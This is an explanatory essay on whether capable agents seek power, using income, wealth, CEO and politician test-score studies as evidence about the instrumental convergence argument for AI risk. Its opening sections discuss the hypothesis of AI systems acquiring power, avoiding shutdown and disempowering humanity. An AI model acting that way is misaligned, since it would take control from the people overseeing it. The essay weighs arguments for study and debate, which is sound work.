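# Intelligence and power-seeking in humans, institutions and animals as evidence about AI

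## The claim, and how people, institutions and animals could test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, including power. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Power here means control over resources, people or events that is useful for many different goals. Money is an everyday example, since more of it would help an abbot, a gambler and a cancer researcher pursue their very different goals.

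One argument that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous relies heavily on this thesis. If almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire power, then an AI system with the wrong goals might try to take control away from people, even if it has no malice toward them and nobody designed it to seek control. The argument is about future machines, but its premise applies to agents in general, which include people, firms, states and animals, at least loosely. These differ greatly in capability, meaning how well an agent can achieve its goals. If capability tends to lead to power-seeking, we should find some sign of it in their records.

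### Bostrom's thesis and the three claims inside it

The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He concludes that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to be kind or modest.

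Bostrom adds that, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. This makes the idea testable on people, because a more intelligent agent should notice more often that power would help, and act on it. The agent need not feel a craving for power. Bostrom points out that we wouldn't normally say a typical person has a "drive" to fill in tax returns, although filing them prevents trouble that would interfere with many other aims.

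Bostrom also says that an agent may do better to leave resources alone if it has no easy way to acquire them or turn them into something useful, or if rivals got to them first. He notes that people usually seek far more than their biological needs require, but that much of this accumulation is about status, mates, friends and influence. He argues that an AI with no society to impress would still not necessarily stop at a modest level, because with mature technology resources could serve almost any goal and would become easier and easier to acquire. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had nothing better to do. On his account, then, evidence that people reach satiation (the point beyond which they no longer want more of something) would not settle whether an AI would.

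Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates claims that need separate support. *Goal Realization* is the claim that several things would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants, for many goals and in many situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In stating the thesis, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it, but the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

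Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank to distinguish Goal Realization, which is about what would serve a goal, from Goal Pursuit, which is about what an agent with several goals will do after weighing them against each other. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Pursuit is also a matter of degree. Most people, including Thorstad, pursue money to some extent. Far fewer pursue it at great expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad attributes this to people not expecting to succeed, and to most of them finding the prospect of ruling the world unappealing anyway.

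A defender of the thesis can reply that the example works only because Thorstad has scruples, and that an AI might have none. Thorstad grants that training may leave AI systems with somewhat wrong goals, but he asks for a separate argument that the goals would be wrong enough for an AI to accept disempowering humanity to achieve them. Scruples could also make evidence from people hard to interpret. If intelligent people turn out not to seek power, the thesis may be false, or it may be true of agents in general while human values restrain people.

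Thorstad argues that mathematical work on the thesis does not close the gap either. He examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They measure a state's power by the most total reward the agent could collect from the next step on, with later rewards discounted, averaged over the rewards it might have. They prove that if the options open from one state include a copy of those open from another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Being shut down is a state that leads only to itself, so it ranks low in power. Thorstad objects that power in this sense is just being well placed to get what one wants. An agent could seek it in order to save the whales, and the theorem doesn't show that it would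 seek control over humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the claim has some truth in it but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

### Three links to test

Goal Realization hardly needs a test, since few people doubt that money or office would help with most aims. Goal Pursuit and its catastrophic version are claims about conduct, so the records of people, firms, states and animals can help test them, provided that we keep three questions separate. The first is whether more capable agents want power more, whether for its own sake or as a means (the link from capability to power motive). The second is whether more capable agents get more income, wealth, office or control, whatever they wanted (the link from capability to attainment). The third is whether agents who already have power seek more (the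 link from attainment to further seeking).

The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. A surgeon may earn a lot because hospitals pay for skill, yet have no interest in power. An ambitious man of low intelligence may want to run the country but never rise above the parish council. Bostrom's remark about recognising reasons is relevant to capability and motive. Whether agents attain power matters because an AI that wanted power but could not get it would be much less worrying. Whether they seek more power after gaining some matters because it bears on how far they go before they stop.

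How an agent gets its power also matters. People usually get high salaries through trade and consent, while the fear about AI is of domination, or control over others against their will. Evidence about salaries therefore bears on that fear only indirectly.

Most kinds of evidence can reach only one or two of the links, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Kind of evidence | Link it can reach | Main difficulty |
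|---|---|---|
| Test scores matched to income and wealth | Capability to attainment | No measure of what anyone wanted |
| Test scores of leaders, executives and politicians | Capability to attainment | The sample starts with people who succeeded |
| Questionnaires on ambition and dominance, alongside an ability test | Capability to power motive | People describe themselves |
| Long-term studies of gifted children | Capability to attainment, and to motive where researchers asked about aims | Everyone in the sample scored high |
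| Cooperation games and crime records | Capability to one part of motive, the willingness to gain at others' expense | Games have small stakes, and records miss undetected crimes |
| Conduct of people who already have wealth or power | Attainment to further seeking | They may have wanted more all along |
| Firms with spare cash and weak oversight | Attainment to further seeking | A manager's aims may differ from the firm's |
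| Conquest by states | Capability to attainment, by domination | Motives are hard to recover |
| Comparisons between species | Capability to attainment | No single test of ability suits every species |

Researchers usually measure people's capability by their cognitive ability, using intelligence tests. Cognitive ability is narrower than capability, because a person can also achieve a great deal through charm, stamina or family wealth.

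### Grace's list of observations

The fullest statement of the sceptical case is a list in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ("x-risk" means existential risk). Grace lists situations in which one party is much more intelligent than another and does not take control of it. She challenges the assumption that an advantage in intelligence will eventually beat other advantages, such as money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness.

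She begins with animals, whose species exist at every level of intelligence. Elephants do not rule gnats or obviously have more control over the environment than gnats do. Among people, the big differences in power do not seem to her to reflect differences in intelligence. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are apparently only slightly more intelligent than average. Mensa, the society for people with very high test scores, is not a major force in the world. People whose work shows that they think well do not seem to have drastically more successful personal lives. She also observes that many of those who become very successful through cognitive skill are writers, actors, songwriters and comedians, who display their thinking to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices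 about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous. She allows that this last pattern may only reflect which fields happen to be winner-take-all.

Grace also disputes a claim that often opens the case for AI risk, that humans triumphed over other species because they are more intelligent. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an American of average intelligence today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that people shared and accumulated over generations, and from being able to coordinate with millions of others. Much of that knowledge was produced by other people's intelligence. She adds that within a single society, geniuses live much like everyone else.

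Grace describes her list as arguments that occurred to her, not a literature review, and marks several items as rough or anecdotal, so it is a set of prompts more than a body of evidence. Nearly all the items concern how much power intelligent beings attain rather than how much they want. That elephants do not rule gnats is little evidence about whether they would like to, and clever people with modest earnings may still strongly want more. The average earnings gap is also a poor guide to the very top, where a few people hold a large share of the money and influence. If its figures are about right, the list does show that a large advantage in test scores does not reliably produce a large advantage in power.

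On motive, she argues that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal, including her own wish for a good romance, if it took no effort or resources. But it would take so much of both that for nearly every human goal it is not worth considering. Whether it would be worthwhile for an AI is, in her phrase, a "quantitative empirical question". Bostrom also makes the pursuit of resources depend on how much it takes to get them, but they disagree about how much easier a takeover would be for an AI.

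### The same cases on the other side

People who find the thesis convincing also point to humans and their institutions. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, quotes Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who called instrumental convergence a very clear argument and said that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations". Hadshar quotes this alongside her own judgement that the conceptual argument for power-seeking seems strong. She judged the direct evidence from AI systems weak at the time, so some of the support had to come from examples outside AI.

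Krakovna gave a personal view in an interview and did not say which corporations or effects she had in mind. According to the published summary, AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she puts more weight on theoretical arguments that also have empirical examples, and counts instrumental convergence among them. But she considers the evidence for power-seeking in AI quite uncertain and warns that power-seeking is hard to tell apart from rational action. The warning also applies to firms, since a company that builds up a cash reserve may be seeking power or just preparing for a bad year.

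Grace and Krakovna could both be right about corporations. Krakovna's remark is about corporations seeking power. Grace agrees that they do, but objects that people and other organisations have mostly kept them under control. Neither compares more capable firms with less capable ones. If all firms seek growth to the same degree, that supports Goal Pursuit, but not the idea that greater capability increases power-seeking. Testing that idea requires measuring capability and power-seeking across many cases to see whether they rise together.

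### Correlation, selection and the direction of the question

Researchers usually report such comparisons as a correlation, written r. It ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. At 1, every case falls exactly on a rising line, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship. To compare measures in different units, such as IQ points and dollars, researchers use the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread. On a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people are more than one SD above the average. IQ tests commonly set the average at 100 and the SD at 15, so Grace's people with an IQ of 130 are two SDs above average. About 2% of the population score that high or higher.

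If the relation is linear, people two SDs above average on one measure will be, on average, two times r SDs above average on the other. For example, if r were 0.3, people with an IQ of 130 would average 0.6 SD above the mean in income. On a bell curve, that is higher than roughly 73% of the population, which is a real advantage but far from dominance. A correlation can also hide a nonlinear relation. If people want more as they grow richer, but only until they are satiated, a single r combines the rise and the plateau into one number.

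Grace's item on earnings is about how much able people earn, and her item on representatives is about how able people in office are. These questions can have very different answers. In an imaginary country of a million adults, 23,000 might have an IQ of 130 or more and 1,000 might hold real power, with 200 people in both groups. A fifth of the powerful would then have an IQ that high, almost nine times the share in the population, and a researcher who studied only the powerful would call ability a great advantage. But 22,800 of the 23,000 able people would have no power, so a researcher who studied only the able would conclude that ability hardly helps. Measuring the advantage properly requires comparing rates. About 0.87% of the able hold power, against about 0.08% of everyone else, so the able are more than ten times as likely to hold power, although very few of them do.

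Mensa's obscurity has a further problem as evidence, because its members chose to join. Intelligent people with powerful jobs may not have applied. This is a selection effect, a pattern caused by how cases entered the sample rather than by a link between the things measured. Selection can even reverse a correlation or create one. Suppose people reach high office through either talent or family connections, and the two are unrelated in the population. Among office-holders, talent and connections will tend to be negatively correlated, because those without connections needed talent to get there. A milder problem is range restriction. When everyone in a study scored near the top of a test, their scores differ little, and the correlation between those scores and anything else shrinks.

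Even a sound correlation does not establish the cause. Rich parents, for example, may raise both a child's test score and the child's later income. The problem is worst for the link between gaining money or power and then seeking more. If a survey finds that wealthy people want more money, researchers can't tell from it whether becoming wealthy increased that desire or the desire came first and helped them become wealthy. To separate the two, they need cases in which people gained money or power for reasons unrelated to how much they wanted it.

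## Population records of test scores, income and wealth

The largest body of evidence on whether capable people attain more comes from studies that tested people's intelligence when they were young and recorded their education, occupation and income years later. Because the tests came first, a salary at 40 cannot have raised a test score at 18, but a common cause such as rich parents could have raised both.

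Strenze (2007) pooled the results of studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. Intelligence correlated at 0.56 with later education across 59 samples and 84,828 people, according to a table in a later survey by Strenze (2015). The correlation was 0.43 with occupational status and only 0.20 with income. Schools select pupils by tests that resemble intelligence tests, while pay also depends on the trade, the region, working hours and luck. Strenze also pooled studies of parents' social position and of school grades, and concluded that intelligence predicts success powerfully, but not overwhelmingly better than either of these does.

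Roughly one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher, which is at least 3 standard deviations (SDs) above average. If the correlation between IQ and income is 0.2, someone with an IQ of 145 has an expected income 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 SD above average, or about the 73rd percentile on a bell curve. For someone with an IQ of 130, the expected income is 0.4 SD above average, or about the 66th percentile.

These are averages, and individuals vary widely around them. At a correlation of r = 0.2, the incomes of people with the same test score spread 98% as widely as those of the whole population (√(1 − r²)). Around 27% of people with an IQ of 145 would have below-average incomes, and about 4% would be in the top 1%, four times the usual share. Real incomes have a long upper tail, so the calculation fits income rank or the logarithm of income better than it fits dollars.

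Researchers still disagree about what produces the correlation. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) describes two camps. One holds that intelligence helps people overcome difficulties and succeed. The other holds that test scores largely reflect a safe and stimulating upbringing, which would have helped people succeed anyway. Marks (2022) compared the two influences in American surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Adding measures of family background, including the parents' income averaged over several years, reduced the estimated influence of ability only slightly, while adding ability greatly reduced the estimated influence of family background. This supports the first camp, although no survey measures everything about a home. *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* (Falch and Sandgren, 2008) used test scores from age ten, before people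 had made any choices about education, and found that most of the earnings advantage from ability came through education.

### The dispute over top earners

A correlation across the whole population is weak evidence about the richest 1%, because they could depart from the general pattern without changing it much. They also have the most money to use for their own ends, so they matter out of proportion to their number in an argument about power.

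In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) ranked about 59,000 Swedish men by wage and compared their average scores on a compulsory military test. Men with higher wages had clearly higher scores across most of the range. But above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at about 1 SD above the mean, and the top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Yet the top 1% earned twice as much as those in the top 2–3%, according to Linköping University (2023). Scores also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply.

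Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau from theories about luck and family advantage. They built on a model by Denrell and Liu (2012), which Oikofuge explains in *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In the model, simulated agents with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. The most skilled agents do well, but they are rare, and luck cannot improve their records much. Moderately skilled agents are far more common, and some have enough early luck to overtake the most skilled. These lucky agents can fill most of the top places, so that the most successful agents are on average less skilled than those just below them. Large random differences in performance can have a similar effect even if one success does not make the next more likely.

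In Finland and Norway, however, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found no plateau. Their paper, *Steeper at the Top* (2024), covers over 350,000 men in each country. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, the top 1% of earners scored on average 1 SD higher than median earners, and scores rose most steeply at the top of the earnings ranking. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners.

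An earlier preliminary note, Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), compared Finnish data with the Swedish results. Terviö divided men into 100 equal groups by earnings. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of test scores, men at the 90th were at about the 68th, and men in the top 1% were at the 80th. Of the men in the top 1% of earnings, 29% scored in the highest of the army's nine bands. In Sweden, the share of men scoring in the highest band was flat between the 90th and 97th percentiles of earnings and fell steeply above that. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar.

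The Swedish sample is large but selective. Keuschnigg and colleagues started with 670,203 people who entered the labour market and kept 59,387 men with test scores and complete earnings records, according to the paper as quoted by the blog washparkprophet (2023).

| | Sweden (Keuschnigg and colleagues) | Finland (Terviö) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 59,387 | 336,000 in the strictest sample |
| Cohort | Tested in 1971–77 or 1980–99; entered the labour market in 1991–2003 | Born in 1962–74 |
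| Age when earning | Eleven years centred on 40 | 35–45 |
| Earnings measure | Wages | Wages plus income from running a business |
| Test | Four parts, before military service | Three parts, in the first weeks of service |
| Test coverage | 94% of each cohort on average | 80% of native-born men |
| Scores at the top | Flat, with a slight dip in the top 1% | Steepest rise in the top 1% |

Age probably doesn't explain the difference, since both studies measured earnings at about the same ages. When Terviö measured earnings at 35–40, which let him add men born up to 1979, the Finnish curve hardly changed. It also changed little when he kept only men with test scores and all eleven years of earnings, left out business income, or replaced the nine-band score with a continuous one. Statistics Finland replaces the wages of the top 1% with that group's median, but this should flatten the curve if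 anything, so it cannot explain why the curve is steep. Missing test scores probably don't explain the difference either. The Finnish army had scores for about 85% of men throughout the upper half of earnings, so the few missing top earners would need very unusual scores to create or hide a plateau.

Other explanations remain speculative. Swedish and Finnish business owners may differ in how much of their income they take as dividends or capital gains, which would change who counts as a top earner. Future top earners may also have tried less hard on the test in Sweden, where men took it before service and some never served. Terviö could not think of an economic mechanism that would make two such similar countries differ only at the top.

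The Swedish sample included only men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, a restriction that Terviö's checks did not apply. It excludes men who were already in full employment by 1990. If able men who started their careers early became top earners unusually often, leaving them out could flatten the curve. Applying the same restriction to the Finnish data would test this.

Small sample size could explain a slight dip in the average score of the Swedish top 1%, but not a plateau across the whole top tenth, which includes nearly 6,000 men. The top 1% includes about 590 men, so chance could move their average by around 0.08 SD in either direction.

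*IQ & Income*, an unreviewed blog post by persistentruminator, suggests that the age of the Swedish men explains the difference between the countries. Among Swedish men 20 years into their careers, average scores still seem to rise with income at the top, while among those ten years in, they are closer to flat. Falch and Sandgren found that the return to ability grows in the first years of work and then levels off, so career stage does matter in general. But it doesn't explain the difference between the countries well, because both main results use earnings from around ages 35 to 45.

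High pay in Sweden may also be unusual. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg studied the large rise in finance wages using Swedish records that include cognitive and non-cognitive ability. They found no evidence that finance workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top, and concluded that these workers were receiving increasing rents, meaning pay beyond what their skills would earn elsewhere. Such rents could plausibly weaken the link between top pay and ability, but this would explain the clash only if it happened less in Finland and Norway, which the Swedish data cannot show.

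The disagreement is mainly about the shape of the curve, since the top 1% of earners score about 1 SD above the middle in all three countries. The comparison is approximate because the Swedish figure is relative to the average man and the other two are relative to median earners. The best-paid men have an average IQ of about 115, so they are clearly more able than most people, but most of them are not exceptional.

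A steep rise at the top is also less remarkable than it sounds. If ability and earnings both followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.4, men at the 80th, 90th and top percentiles of earnings would on average be at about the 60th, 65th and 78th percentiles of ability, close to Terviö's figures of 60, 68 and 80. The curve steepens because people in the top 1% of a bell curve are much further from their neighbours than people near the middle are, so the rise does not require ability to matter more at the top. The Swedish plateau, however, does need a special explanation. The correlation of 0.4 is about twice Strenze's, probably in part because earnings averaged over eleven years contain less noise than income in a single year.

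The plateau, even if real, describes how able top earners are, not how much able people earn, so it would not show that earnings stop rising with ability above an IQ of 115. When Terviö instead grouped Finnish men by test score, average earnings rose with scores across the whole range, and slightly faster at the top. Men in the top 1% of test scores had wages in the national top 1% in about 11% of the years between ages 35 and 45, a large advantage, though they were still outside the top 1% in most years.

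The tests cannot distinguish between extremely able people, because the highest of the nine bands begins about 1.75 SDs above average and was designed to hold roughly the top 4%. The main dispute is therefore about moderately or highly able people, not the rare geniuses in Grace's list.

### Ability and wealth

Wealth is closer than wages to what people usually mean by power, because it is the accumulated stock that someone can spend, lend or use to buy control of a company. Zagorsky (2007) tested whether wealth rises with ability in the American survey that began in 1979. Among the 7,403 people he tracked, test scores correlated at 0.30 with later income, according to a scatterplot reprinted in a Macmillan textbook. But after holding other characteristics constant, he found no statistically detectable relation between test scores and wealth.

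Test scores are probably less strongly related to wealth than to income. Two people on the same salary may save very different amounts, and inheritance, marriage, divorce and house prices can change a person's wealth without changing what an employer would pay for their work. Survey answers about wealth are also error-prone, since people must estimate the value of their homes and investments, and these errors weaken correlations. A null result after statistical adjustment can be misleading too. If intelligent people become rich partly because they get more education, a regression that holds education constant removes that part of the effect.

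Clever people might also invest better. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2011) matched Finnish military test scores to share ownership and found that people with higher scores were more likely to own shares, even among the affluent and after adjusting for wealth and income. The pattern held when they used sibling data to control for family background. High scorers also held more diversified portfolios and earned better returns for the risk they took. Ability could therefore increase wealth through investing as well as through pay, but only for people who have something to invest.

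Swedish tax records support a stronger link than Zagorsky found. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) matched military test scores for men born between 1951 and 1975 to their incomes in 2005–2007. Men who scored one standard deviation higher had about 20% higher labour earnings. For capital income (interest, dividends and profits from selling property or shares), the coefficient was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale. They round this to 60%, but the exact conversion is about 75%.

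Bastani and colleagues conclude that ability predicts capital income much better than labour earnings. This holds for the slope, meaning how much income changes with each step in ability, but not for how closely individual men follow the pattern. Test scores and year of birth together accounted for about 5% of the variation in each kind of income, so the correlation between test scores and either kind is at most about 0.22. The slope is three times as steep for capital income because capital income is much more unequal, so the same correlation corresponds to a larger difference in income. A man's test score therefore gives about as little information about his rank in capital income as about his rank in earnings.

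To explain the steep slope, Bastani and colleagues treat capital income as savings, s, multiplied by the rate of return, r (not the correlation here). If θ stands for ability, the effect of a small increase in it is

d(rs)/dθ = (dr/dθ)s + r(ds/dθ).

The first term is the extra return on existing savings, and the second is the return on extra savings. For example, one man might save 100,000 kronor and earn 3%, while a more able man saves 150,000 and earns 4%. The second man saves 50% more and earns a rate a third higher, but his return is twice as large, at 6,000 kronor a year instead of 3,000.

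When Bastani and colleagues controlled for estimated past savings, the coefficient for capital income fell from 0.56 to 0.45. Higher savings, at least as estimated from household surveys, therefore explain only about a fifth of the relation. They also found that more able men earned higher returns on their wealth.

In their data, among men registered as heirs between 2001 and 2005, those who received something had nearly twice as much capital income as those who received nothing. But controlling for inheritance only reduced the coefficient for ability from 0.58 to 0.55. Inheritances thus add large differences in capital income that have little to do with test scores, which helps explain why wealth is only loosely correlated with ability even though abler men have more of it on average.

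Family background matters more than the inheritance result alone might suggest. When Bastani and colleagues compared brothers, the coefficient for capital income fell by 42%, to about 0.32, and the coefficient for labour earnings fell by about 22%, to about 0.14. Brothers share parents and usually a home, so comparing them removes much of what makes one family richer than another. The more able brother still tended to earn more from both work and capital. This is better evidence that ability itself helps than a comparison across families, although brothers can also differ in health, motivation or how their parents treated them.

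These figures do not settle how closely ability and wealth are related. The tax records miss gains on houses or shares that the owner has not sold, and 24% of the men had no capital income at all, so the main regression leaves them out. Zagorsky measured total wealth, but with a survey and a smaller sample. The studies suggest that able people do somewhat better at acquiring wealth, but that most differences in wealth come from something else. Nearly all the register evidence is about men, because only men had to take the military test. Bastani and colleagues partly checked this with school grades and found a similar gap between labour and capital income for women.

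### What the records leave out

These records support a modest link between capability and attainment, but the link arises mostly through exchange and gifts, not domination. An able person who earns a high salary may be no better than others at getting anything from people who refuse to trade.

Tax records also don't show people's motives. High scorers may earn more because employers want their skills, so test scores could correlate with income even if high scorers want power no more than anyone else.

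The Finnish army did ask about something closer to motive. Along with the intelligence test, conscripts answered 218 yes-or-no questions, which the army turned into scores for eight traits, including self-confidence and leadership motivation. Terviö combined the eight scores into one measure, which correlated at 0.41 with cognitive ability. But he weighted the traits by how well they predicted later earnings, so the correlation does not show whether more intelligent conscripts were more eager to lead.

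## Test scores of leaders, executives and politicians

Besides having money, a person can have power by holding a post that gives them control over other people, such as head of a team, a company or a country. Psychologists who study leadership distinguish emergence (whether a group comes to treat someone as its leader) from effectiveness (how well that person leads). Emergence is closer to gaining power, because even a bad leader holds the post.

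*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) cites two meta-analyses which found that intelligence predicts who emerges as a leader and how effective leaders are. The later one, by Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), found a correlation of only 0.17 between leaders' tested intelligence and other people's opinions of them, such as how effective they seemed. At that correlation, leaders who scored two standard deviations above the average leader would on average get better ratings than about 63% of leaders. Range restriction may make the link with effectiveness look weaker than it is, because only people who already lead can be rated on how well they lead.

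Tested intelligence also differs from perceived intelligence. If researchers ask colleagues to rate a leader's intelligence and leadership, those who admire the leader will probably rate both highly. A strong correlation between the two ratings would then be weak evidence that intelligence helps people lead.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

Antonakis and colleagues suspected that the relation was not linear. They tested Simonton's 1985 theory, which assumes a group whose intelligence follows a bell curve. Members can follow a leader who is up to about 1 SD more intelligent than they are, and may criticise or challenge a leader who is less intelligent than they are. The leader's influence depends on the share of the group who can follow, minus the share who can criticise.

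Suppose the leader is z SDs above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below that level. Then Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) can follow the leader and 1 − Φ(z) can criticise, which gives

influence = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1.

The model subtracts the share of the group that can criticise the leader from the share that can follow. The difference is highest when the leader is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, standard deviations (SDs) above the group's average intelligence. At that level, about 31% of the group can follow the leader and 12% can criticise. A leader 3 SDs above the average has almost no critics, but only about 2% of the group can follow. The model assumes that very intelligent leaders do not simplify what they say, since this might seem condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others.

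The best IQ for a leader depends on the group's average IQ. Antonakis and colleagues estimated that the people under a typical middle manager had an average IQ of about 106, and so predicted that perceived leadership would peak when the manager's IQ was around 124. They gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level leaders in 30 countries, most of them from seven multinational companies. Subordinates, peers and superiors rated how much each leader behaved in ways people associate with good leadership. After the researchers adjusted for personality, age, gender, company and country, the ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

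The evidence for the decline is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Fradera (2017), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the leaders' average IQ was 111 and that the decline was statistically clear only above about 128. If the leaders' scores varied as much as those of the general population, only about 50 of them were above that level. Selection for promotion could also explain part of the decline. If managers can win promotion through either technical skill or skill with people, the most intelligent managers may be worse with people on average, even if intelligence doesn't make them worse. The adjustment for personality reduces this problem but may not remove it.

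The study also measured opinions of leaders, not their results. According to a University of Lausanne summary, Antonakis expects a very high IQ to be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge a leader mainly on performance. In Simonton's research on American presidents, more brilliant presidents seemed to perform better overall, but the brightest entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. If that pattern is general, high intelligence could make someone better at using power but slightly worse at winning it from voters.

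### Swedish chief executives

The Swedish military test records allow a more direct study of who becomes a chief executive (CEO). Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched them to a nearly complete sample of the male CEOs of Swedish companies. Their data cover 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point in 2004–2010. Only 148 ran a large company, defined as one with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion).

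The conscription records include height, cognitive ability and a "noncognitive" score that psychologists gave after an interview. Conscripts got a higher noncognitive score if they seemed willing to take responsibility, independent, outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and ready to show initiative. The median large-company CEO scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Adams and colleagues also weighted the three traits by how well they predicted becoming a CEO of any kind. Noncognitive ability had a weight of 58%, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%.

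Willingness to take responsibility is similar to wanting to lead, so the noncognitive score may partly reflect a desire for power. But the psychologists were not measuring ambition itself, and they gave no credit for a strong desire to serve in the military.

On the combined measure, the median large-company CEO ranked above 95% of men, but more than 60,000 men still had a better combination of traits than he did. About half of the 148 large-company CEOs were in this higher-scoring group, so roughly one in 800 of its members ran a large company during those seven years. Among all other men, the rate was about one in 16,000. Men in the higher-scoring group were therefore about 20 times as likely to reach such a post, although hardly any of them did.

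Even with perfect selection, nearly all of the 60,000 able men would never have run a large company, because there were so few posts. The ranking of the 148 men who got the posts is a better test than the number who didn't. If the posts had gone strictly to the men with the best combination of traits, all 148 would have come from the top 0.012%, but half of them ranked below the top 5%.

Many able men may not have wanted to run a large company. Adams and colleagues found that about 18,000 of the high scorers worked in corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. That is more than 100 high-scoring managers for every large-company CEO. The researchers doubt that so many people who had chosen a business career would turn down the top job, and suggest that experience, connections and luck also matter. However, they had no data on what the managers wanted, and some may have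 liked running a department but not wanted to run a multinational.

CEOs of larger companies tended to score higher, but so did people in several professions with much less control over others. The table shows the average scores converted to an IQ scale and includes the politicians discussed below.

| Group of Swedish men | SDs above the average man | Approximate IQ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 1.21 | 118 | Adams and colleagues |
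| CEOs, assets above 10 billion kronor | 1.04 | 116 | Adams and colleagues |
| Engineers | 1.02 | 115 | Adams and colleagues |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 | 113 | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| Lawyers | 0.78 | 112 | Adams and colleagues |
| Mayors | 0.68 | 110 | Dal Bó and colleagues |
| CEOs, assets below 100 million kronor | 0.45 | 107 | Adams and colleagues |
| CEOs who were heirs in family firms | 0.30 | 105 | Adams and colleagues |

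The heirs had only slightly above-average ability, yet their families handed them control of a company. But founders of family firms scored only a little higher, although many had built their companies themselves.

Ability also explains little of what CEOs earn. Large-company CEOs earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the three traits. Among CEOs, the traits accounted for about 9% of the variation in pay and 7% of the variation in company size. Pay rose with cognitive ability and showed no sign of falling at the top, even when the researchers split the highest scorers into four groups of about 1% of the population each. So if people see very intelligent leaders less favorably, the pay of Swedish CEOs doesn't reflect it.

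### Looking back from success

There is no equivalent military record for American executives, so Jonathan Wai estimated their ability from where they studied. Adams and colleagues report his finding (Wai 2013) that 38.6% of the CEOs of Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest US companies by revenue) had attended a school whose required test scores probably put them in the top 1% of ability. If ability made no difference, the figure would be about 1%.

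The method has two weaknesses. Some students get into selective universities through family or sporting talent, so attending one doesn't prove a top score. The university may also help its graduates regardless of their ability, through useful friends and a name that impresses employers. The Swedish estimate, which used actual scores, was far lower, with only 17% of large-company CEOs in the top 4% for cognitive ability. Part of the gap may be real, because Fortune 500 companies are larger on average than the Swedish ones.

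If Wai's figure were exactly right, about 193 Fortune 500 CEOs would come from the top 1% in ability, a group of roughly 2.4 million American adults. About one in 12,000 people in that group would run such a company, compared with about one in 775,000 other adults. Although people in the top 1% would be about 60 times as likely as other adults to have the job, almost none of them would have it.

Studies that include only people who reached the top can't show why they got there and other able people didn't, or whether the others wanted to.

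### Politicians, and who stands for office

Elections let researchers study some of the people who failed, because parties publish the names of their losing candidates. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used records of more than 200,000 people who stood for Swedish municipal councils or parliament between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. It matched the men born in 1951–1980 to their military test results.

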